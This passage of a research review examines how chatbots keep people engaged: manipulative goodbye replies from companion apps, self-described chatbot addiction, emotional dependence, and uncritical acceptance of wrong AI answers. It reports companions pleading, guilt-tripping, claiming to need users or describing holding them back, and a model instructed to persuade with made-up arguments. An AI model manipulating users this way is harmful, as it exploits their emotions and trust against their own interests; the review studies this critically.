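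De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to test whether such replies work. In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results with the audit. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

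| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
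| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement is based on the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. The most effective reply, in which the chatbot said only that it had one more thing to say, kept people for about 80 extra seconds. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long acquaintance.

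Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed after the hint. Angrier participants sent more messages but did not stay longer, which is consistent with sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The evidence on feelings is weaker than the rest because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, and participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended.

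The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and an app that counts messages would record each repeated goodbye as engagement. Many were polite. When the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, they offered to come back after eight that evening.

### What the tactics cost the companies

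The cruder tactics could drive customers away. People who read the replies that described physical restraint or claimed to need the user were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint at something more, which held people longest, did not significantly raise any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and nobody observed whether real customers left.

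A company that tested several replies and kept whichever produced the longest conversations would probably end up with the hint. The audit doesn't suggest that companies had done this, since the most common tactic, complaining that the user was leaving too soon, was much less effective. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote instructions for these replies or the models learned them in training, for example by being trained for users' approval. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written to be possessive may object to a goodbye because its fans enjoy that. Flourish used none of these tactics in the audit, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without them.

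The harm also varies between tactics. A chatbot that claims to suffer when its user leaves is inventing a reason for her to stay. A promise of one more thing is manipulative if nothing worth hearing follows, but friends often say the same when parting, and sometimes they do have something to tell. Staying an extra eighty seconds matters little if it happens once. It could matter more to someone who is trying to get to bed and has the same exchange several times a night, but these experiments covered only single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot.

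### Self-described addicts and the account-deletion message

Some people say they can't stop using chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a study led from the University of British Columbia. The "genie" in the title refers to these users' shared ability to get exactly what they asked for with almost no effort.

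In 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-play, often several stories at once with characters they had designed. One person wrote that they had lost interest in everything else. Another 86 entries described attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In 13, people asked endless questions and told themselves they were being productive. The remaining entries gave too little information to classify. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down.

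A chatbot always has another reply, and a user who gets bored can start a new conversation. Shen and colleagues consider this lack of a stopping point a dark pattern similar to endless scrolling. That seems too broad, since a dictionary has no stopping point either. A better example is the message that Character.ai displayed when someone tried to delete an account, which warned that the user would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". This was a fixed notice, unlike the model-generated replies in the farewell audit. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, who blames deliberate design decisions by some companies for keeping people online regardless of their health.

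Deleting the app was among the most common ways of trying to stop, but 13 of the 28 entries that described breaking the habit called it helpful. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better. Among people absorbed in role-play, 18 of 19 entries on hobbies or substitutes such as writing and gaming called them helpful. All four people attached to a chatbot who tried spending more time with others found it helpful, but three role-players who tried the same did not. These numbers are far too small to base treatment on, but they suggest that people were using chatbots to meet quite different needs.

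The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and kept only those in which people reported the problem in themselves. The sample therefore can't show how common such use is, and it excludes people who enjoy role-play without trouble. It also can't show whether the chatbot use came before related problems. Twenty-two of the role-play entries mentioned excessive daydreaming, which for some writers had been a problem long before they found a chatbot. Whether "addiction" is the right word is also disputed. But the posts are good evidence that some people want to stop and find it hard, which figures on time spent can't show.

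### Telling a good product from one that is hard to leave

People also stay because they like what they are using. A reader may finish a novel at two in the morning and be glad of it, and a student may ask a chatbot twenty questions because the chemistry is finally making sense. Their usage records would look much like those of someone who wished she had stopped an hour earlier, so a company or researcher needs to measure something besides session length to tell them apart.

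One option is to ask people about particular posts or conversations, as Milli and colleagues did, preferably the next day, when curiosity or anger has faded. Another is to track return visits. Milli and colleagues describe recommenders that use these to estimate lasting value, on the theory that people decide more deliberately when opening an app than when watching the next clip. Return visits are a better sign of value than minutes spent, but people can also come back out of habit and regret it.

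Asking people to choose in advance tests present bias more directly. An app could ask them at noon when they want to stop that evening. If most picked a time and went well past it, the product's quality alone would not easily explain the extra use. If they rarely wanted a limit, or happily removed it the next day, the case for harm would be weaker.

The most convincing test is to remove one feature for a randomly chosen group of users. A companion app could give half its users a plain goodbye for a month, then compare their sleep, mood and opinion of the app with those of the other half. If they spent less time on the app and were just as satisfied, the old reply had been holding them without doing them any good. If they missed the old reply, the company could fairly defend it. Platforms already run randomised tests to find out which version brings more people back. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*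 reports that X's code reserves a place in the feed for a survey, so asking people there whether they regretted the last half hour would take little extra work.

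## Emotional dependence on chatbots and companions

People also stay with a chatbot because they have grown fond of it. Emotional dependence means continuing to seek comfort or company from an AI system in a way that the person finds hard to stop or that harms other parts of the person's life. Fondness or daily use alone does not meet this definition.

Seeking comfort from AI is already common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. Most of these people had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app made for companionship.

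### How attachment forms

A man whose marriage has just ended is awake at three in the morning. He doesn't want to wake his brother, so he tells a chatbot about the divorce. It answers within seconds, agrees that the nights must be hard and asks a follow-up question. It will do the same tomorrow, however often he repeats himself.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) compares companion apps, which offer sympathetic words at any hour and rarely criticise, with other attachments, such as those to friends and pets. Friends can sympathise too, but they are often busy and sometimes disapprove, while pets don't disapprove but can't put their owners' feelings into words. De Freitas also describes an interview study of 14 Replika users, in which some kept the app open while they worked and others talked to it before going to sleep.

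Confiding in a chatbot seems to strengthen a user's attachment to it. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, expressed dependence after telling a chatbot about their problems and receiving support. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". When confiding brings relief, the chatbot becomes a more obvious place to take the next worry. Friendships grow in much the same way, but friends eventually need support too.

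Chatbots usually make no demands on their users, which is presumably part of their appeal, but some companions do. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. De Freitas argues that displays of need, including the farewell messages that plead with users to stay, draw on people's urge to look after others. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. This idea is plausible but still needs testing.

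### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person can reach for her phone in every queue while rarely enjoying what she finds there. It is more worrying if people come to miss a chatbot more while enjoying it less than if they also enjoy it more, as they might in any good friendship.

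Kirk and colleagues tested whether friendlier chatbots produce that second pattern. To vary a model's friendliness by measured amounts, they changed its internal calculations rather than giving it written instructions, which a participant's messages can override.

While a language model writes, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes replies friendlier when added to those numbers. Friendlier here meant more humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences of its own, and signs of personal interest in the user. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of this list:

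new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

The setting λ controls how strongly Llama-3.1-70B seeks a relationship with the user. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is effusive, and at −1 it is formal and distant. The researchers made five versions across this range and confirmed with 297 people that relationship-seeking behaviour rose with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

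Each of the 2,028 adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later. Nearly nine in ten participants finished each study. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week study.

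| Measure, on a 0–100 scale | Average difference, warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not detectable) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Mood after talking | +2.5 | Gap shrank |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all, faster with warm versions |
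| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

People tired slightly of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones, so most of the difference in enjoyment disappeared. But sadness at parting rose, much of it in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of that increase may have been the ordinary sadness of ending a routine.

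Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and about 44% did. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people in another study who had talked to a model only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. Overall, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye even to the coldest.

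Among individual participants, Kirk and colleagues found that liking and wanting both rose for 45%, while 23% came to want the model more but like it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person would show this second pattern. For warm versions combined with personal conversations, the figure was one in 11. The reported odds imply that roughly 21% of people with a cold version showed the pattern, compared with 25% of those with a warm one. The pattern is an early warning sign but far from a diagnosis, because the study sorted everyone into four groups by how their two trends moved, and a slight drift could be enough to put someone in this one.

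### Well-being and the most attractive dose

Four weeks of talking to a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social ties combined). The estimates were precise enough to make an average effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a group that had only a single conversation suggests that this gap arose because discussing policy improved emotional health, rather than because discussing personal matters harmed it.

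All the participants in the four-week study used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether a month of daily conversations is better or worse than a month without them.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort some people feel around robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, so ordinary assistants were already fairly near the most attractive level and getting closer to it.

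A company that compares chatbot personalities in single conversations would probably choose one close to what users like most at first. It would overestimate how much they will enjoy that personality later, and it would not detect their sadness at parting with it.

Access to past chats made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is possibly because warm versions of the chatbot seemed to know people personally even without it. Warm versions also shifted people's view of their chatbot about 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the study.

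### Trials that found little change

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

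However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Unlike the first result, this one does not come from random assignment. Someone having a miserable month may talk to a chatbot for longer because she is miserable.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This makes a large average effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, because a trial with about 90 people per group will usually miss effects smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. Such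 effects can be good, for example if a shy person practises a difficult conversation before having it.

In a third trial, 89 people used an assistant for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as normal. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), which describes this earlier experiment, says that those assigned to use the assistant reported more attachment to it, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. This fits the findings of Kirk and colleagues better than it might seem to, since missing a chatbot a little more is much milder than being unable to stop using it.

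### A year later

Dependence could take longer than a month to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and had come to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being.

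The links between chatbot use and later well-being are small. After the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and later use, how intensively people used the chatbot at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later. Early use one standard deviation above average was indirectly associated, through continued heavy use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

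Zhang and colleagues believe that chatbot use displaces time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The association between intensity of use and well-being through time with others was about −0.02. The remaining direct association was −0.06, though it was not statistically significant. Most of the link may therefore have another explanation. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being for this analysis in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show which changed first. A single event could also cause all three changes. For example, a woman whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot in the evenings.

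Of the people who began the study, 743 (63%) didn't answer the second survey, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, 100 heavy users might show no average change over the year because half became 2 points happier and half became 2 points less happy. If only 10 of the happier users and 30 of the less happy ones answered the second survey, their average would fall by 1 point, and the results would show an average harm that didn't exist. If the most distressed users had stopped answering instead, the results would have missed real harm.

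Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust their estimates of later chatbot use for dropout from the study. The results suggested that unmeasured traits that made people more likely to reply were also associated with heavier use, so the 439 who stayed may have been more committed to their chatbots than those who dropped out. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about people who never replied. Among those who did reply, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, which is at least good evidence that many users can stop.

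A year after the five-week experiment, Suh and colleagues also followed up with 114 of its participants. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had higher scores for problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and emotional use explained the most. This may be partly because the questionnaire counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom of problematic use.

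### Why lonely users make correlations hard to read

*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who talked to chatbots as they would to a friend were lonelier and had less support from other people than students who didn't use chatbots. This difference could easily arise even if chatbots made people less lonely.

A survey can make a companion app look harmful even when it helps, if lonely people are more likely to use it. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are lonely. Thirty of them start using a companion app, as do 45 of the other 900, so 40% of users are lonely before the app has had any effect, compared with under 8% of non-users. If the app then cures ten users of their loneliness, about 27% of users are still lonely, more than three times the rate among non-users.

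SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also led by Yutong Zhang, in which the people who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being. The pattern was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", a quick fix that lacks what people need in the long run. But comparing users with one another does not show that confiding in chatbots lowers well-being, because people generally have more to confide when their lives are going badly, and those with no one else to tell will tell a chatbot. The randomised trials avoid this problem and have found much smaller effects than the surveys suggest.

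### Relief from loneliness

Experiments also provide the best evidence of benefit. De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, sessions continued to bring relief, but the effect did not build up. The relief is still worth having, though it doesn't remove the need to look for the cause of the loneliness.

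De Freitas's review describes a six-week study of college students in which a wellness companion reduced loneliness, compared with no app, and increased students' sense of connection to their university. This is evidence that companions don't inevitably draw people away from others. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which gave them an advantage, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

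A man who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning probably has no one else to talk to at that hour. If he still prefers the chatbot on Saturday afternoon, when his brother has invited him to lunch, it may be doing him some harm.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) surveyed 467 adults who use AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more people felt that the relationship gave them care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in how lonely they were. A companion may meet a need during the conversation without changing much in the rest of a person's life, although a single survey can't show what would have happened without the companion.

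### Whether to call it addiction

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is addicted to chatbots in the clinical sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that the studies show people form meaningful bonds with machines but do not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Attachment in the psychological sense combines wanting to stay close, seeking comfort when distressed, feeling secure enough to explore the world, and suffering on separation. Problematic use involves losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not qualify by itself.

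The review itself was not designed to find every study, and the records of its original search had not survived, so each source had to be verified afterwards. De Freitas covers much of the same field and concludes that companion users show all four parts of attachment, though he concedes that the evidence is weakest for security.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* argues more broadly against the addiction label. Researchers have built at least four scales to measure ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. These criteria can mislead, because a programmer may think about ChatGPT all morning for work, while someone who thinks about alcohol all morning may well have a problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports survey evidence that over 76% of regular users show mild to moderate problematic use. With a share that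 high, the scale is probably counting a lot of ordinary use as problematic. Of the 36 studies of dependence in that review, 19 were correlational, and their scales had not been validated enough.

Other researchers think the word fits. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, point out that behavioural addictions need no drug. Chatbots are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little risk of rejection, which could reinforce a habit. They describe a 30-year-old software developer who began by asking a chatbot for occasional advice about her marriage. Within months she was talking to it for several hours a day, often late at night, and talking less and less to her husband. She came to believe that he was secretly writing the chatbot's messages. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, therapy and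 less time with the chatbot. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that the case can't show what caused her illness.

Shen and colleagues also use the word "addiction", and their self-described addicts reported failed attempts to cut down, which is the kind of evidence the critics ask for. In *Big tech, the state, or you?*, Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026) ask who is responsible for "generative AI addiction", but they call the evidence preliminary.

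Even critics of the term "chatbot addiction" accept that chatbot use can become a problem, and nobody has established chatbot addiction as a diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, found that researchers did not agree on what they were measuring. For now, "emotional dependence" is the safer term for people who want to stop and can't, and no one knows how many of them there are. Calling ordinary comfort an addiction could shame people out of something that helps them, but refusing to use the word at all could make it harder for others to get treatment.

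### When a company changes a companion

A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot overnight. Replika once stopped letting users engage in erotic role-play with their companions. De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterward, users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health and wrote that the companion they knew was gone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, some ChatGPT users reacted similarly, but less strongly. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the earlier version.

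Customers also complain when a company spoils a favourite app, so the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and said they would mourn only a pet more, though they did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing it than by losing a favourite game character, brand or car. They also felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to their assistant than to anyone in their lives.

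These were active Replika users predicting their own feelings, and people who post on Reddit are probably more upset than users who don't. Still, the results show that some users experience a product update as a bereavement. Their grief doesn't mean the bond was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. But it shows how dependence on a companion differs from dependence on glasses, which any optician can replace. Companion users depend on one company to preserve a particular personality, and the company may change it for legal or commercial reasons that have nothing to do with them.

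### Teenagers

A 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. According to De Freitas's summary, a third had chosen a companion over a person for a conversation about something important, and 31% found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The survey also found that 18% practised social interactions with companions and 12% used them for emotional support. These figures don't measure harm, and some uses may help. For example, a shy boy may benefit from rehearsing how to ask a classmate to a party, especially if he goes on to ask her.

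The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that more than half used chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. We can't tell from the survey whether chatbots had made these children less interested in their classmates or the children had already been lonely or bullied.

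The experiments are of little use for judging the risk to teenagers, because Kirk and colleagues and the researchers behind the five-week trial recruited only adults. A month of polite conversation is also very different from a 14-year-old's love for a character. De Freitas suspects that adolescents are more vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops ahead of their impulse control. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which have led to changes in safeguards. Those cases are a strong reason for caution, but they can't show how often companions harm or help teenagers. Parents may not know either, since Prinstein found that children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

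## Accepting an AI answer without checking it

A person can rely on a chatbot without being fond of it. She asks a question, reads the answer and decides within seconds whether to use it. This is usually harmless, because the answer is right or the matter is trivial. But she may accept a wrong answer she could have caught, and be more confident in it than she would have been in her own.

### Offloading and surrender

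Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Someone who uses her phone's calculator to split a restaurant bill offloads the division, but she still decides who owes what and would notice if the screen showed $900 each. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no checking. She would surrender if she sent a chatbot a photo of the bill and passed its figures on to her friends without looking at them.

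In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish careful from careless use of AI by whether the person's own reasoning stays active. An observer can't tell the two apart when the AI is right, because both kinds of user will accept the answer. The researchers therefore had the AI give wrong answers some of the time.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

If a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, the pen costs 50 cents. Many people first think it costs $1, but then the notebook would cost $11 and the pair $12. Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles like this in three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts in total.

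In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. A third had no AI, and the rest could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers secretly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

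People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to a chatbot solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of about 15. These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, consulting it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 46 points when the chatbot was right and lowered that chance by about 27 points when it was wrong.

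The 80% figure overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were already tempted to give, and those working without AI answered wrongly more than half the time. A participant who wrongly concluded that the pen costs $1, then saw the chatbot give the same answer, counts as having followed bad advice. The 15-point loss is a better measure of the damage.

Access to AI also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the AI's advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not detectably less confident.

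A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Participants with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, they did better than people who had neither AI nor a time limit, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways.

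In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% among people without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong and not just more suspicious.

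### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but it is often wiser not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animated film, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that accepting its advice could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool.

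In one of the study's experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. Across all the groups that had no money at stake, access to AI lowered accuracy from 27% to 9%. In the only experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100. The fall in accuracy shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, since some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

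In the early experiments there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so participants who had any answer to offer had little reason to decline. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one and did neither if they declined. When the researchers reminded participants of these terms before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the time and people with it declined 8% of the time. Judging by the average scores, a typical participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

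Payment led people to consult the AI less often and raised their accuracy slightly, from 11% to 16%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

### Whether accepting the answer is irrational

"Surrender" sounds like a failing, but Shaw and Nave write that it isn't inherently irrational, since it can be best to defer to a system that is usually more accurate than oneself. Their own results show how accurate it has to be. If the chatbot is right with probability p, a person with access to it will be right, on average, in this percentage of cases:

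71p + 31(1 − p)

This is greater than the 46% that people achieved alone when p is above 37.5%. In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, so access to the chatbot raised average accuracy by about five points even though the researchers had sabotaged it. The table repeats the calculation with unrounded figures and adds the two groups from the third experiment.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Access helps if AI is right more than |
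|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

People who received pay and feedback did much better on their own, so the AI had to be more accurate to help them. A chatbot that was right half the time did not improve their results.

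Participants in the film study could also defend accepting the AI's answers. Most had probably used chatbots that were usually right, and nobody told them that this one would nearly always be wrong on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about one character's car wrong, but they often answered the others correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If people do, that might be quite reasonable.

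People can also make the opposite mistake and trust advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which advice improved people's decisions, but by less than it could have, because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. They apparently thought that an adviser might know more in general but not in this case. A campaign to make everyone distrust AI could therefore make some people's decisions worse.

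### What the average leaves out

The 37.5% figure applies to people who solve about half of the puzzles alone. Suppose an experienced pharmacist answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly on her own, 98% when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong. The AI would have to be right more than 95% of the time to improve her accuracy.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each error the AI introduces does ten times as much damage as each error it prevents, the break-even point in the first experiment rises from 37.5% to about 86%. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system should help when it is right and do no harm when it is wrong. Even with pay and feedback, his participants did about 19 points worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. But Nave's standard is very demanding, since an AI that was right 99% of the time could fail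 it and still be well worth using.

Misplaced confidence can do harm that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is probably less likely to ask a colleague before acting on it than someone who feels unsure. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Answers that people felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct, but their confidence gave little indication that the chatbot had misled them.

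People often can't correct for this because they can't tell when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In one experiment, the fifth discussion was about the correctly answered question that the student had been most confident about, and the model argued for the wrong answer with every student.

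Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the previously reliable model talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the unreliable model. Among students who had received no feedback, it was 38% for the reliable model and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be chance. Students trusted the model from the start rather than building up trust gradually, and they lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes.

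The students showed some judgment. At the start of the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with them on a question they felt sure about, it changed their minds 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. It changed far fewer minds when it gave an answer without arguing for it. An ordinary assistant's mistakes may therefore be easier to resist than these results suggest.

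Outside a laboratory, feedback often comes late or not at all. Someone who rewrites a job application on a chatbot's advice and never hears back can't tell whether the advice was to blame. The woman who sent her sister the chatbot's message will never find out what a gentler one would have achieved. Feedback is most useful in the experiments, but it is scarcest for personal questions, where people find the answers hardest to check.

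### Reliance when errors are rare

As models improve, accepting an answer unchecked becomes a better bet. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a simple formula for the accuracy of a person and an AI working together:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

A person can stop checking an AI's answers and still get better results if the AI improves enough. If the AI errs 20% of the time and she catches half of its errors, her final answer is right 90% of the time. If a better AI errs 2% of the time and she never checks, her answer is right 98% of the time.

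A more accurate AI can lead to more wrong final answers if people check its work much less. Suppose the AI's error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, but the user now catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The share of wrong final answers rises from 4% to 6.4%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that the benefit of a better AI depends on how people misjudge its ability and adjust their own effort.

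It is sensible to check somewhat less as errors become rarer, because each check is less likely to find one. If a check takes five minutes and catches half of all errors, a user finds one mistake for every 50 minutes of checking when 20% of answers are wrong. When 2% are wrong, she finds one for every eight hours or so. That is a poor use of time for restaurant suggestions, but probably worthwhile for a tax return.

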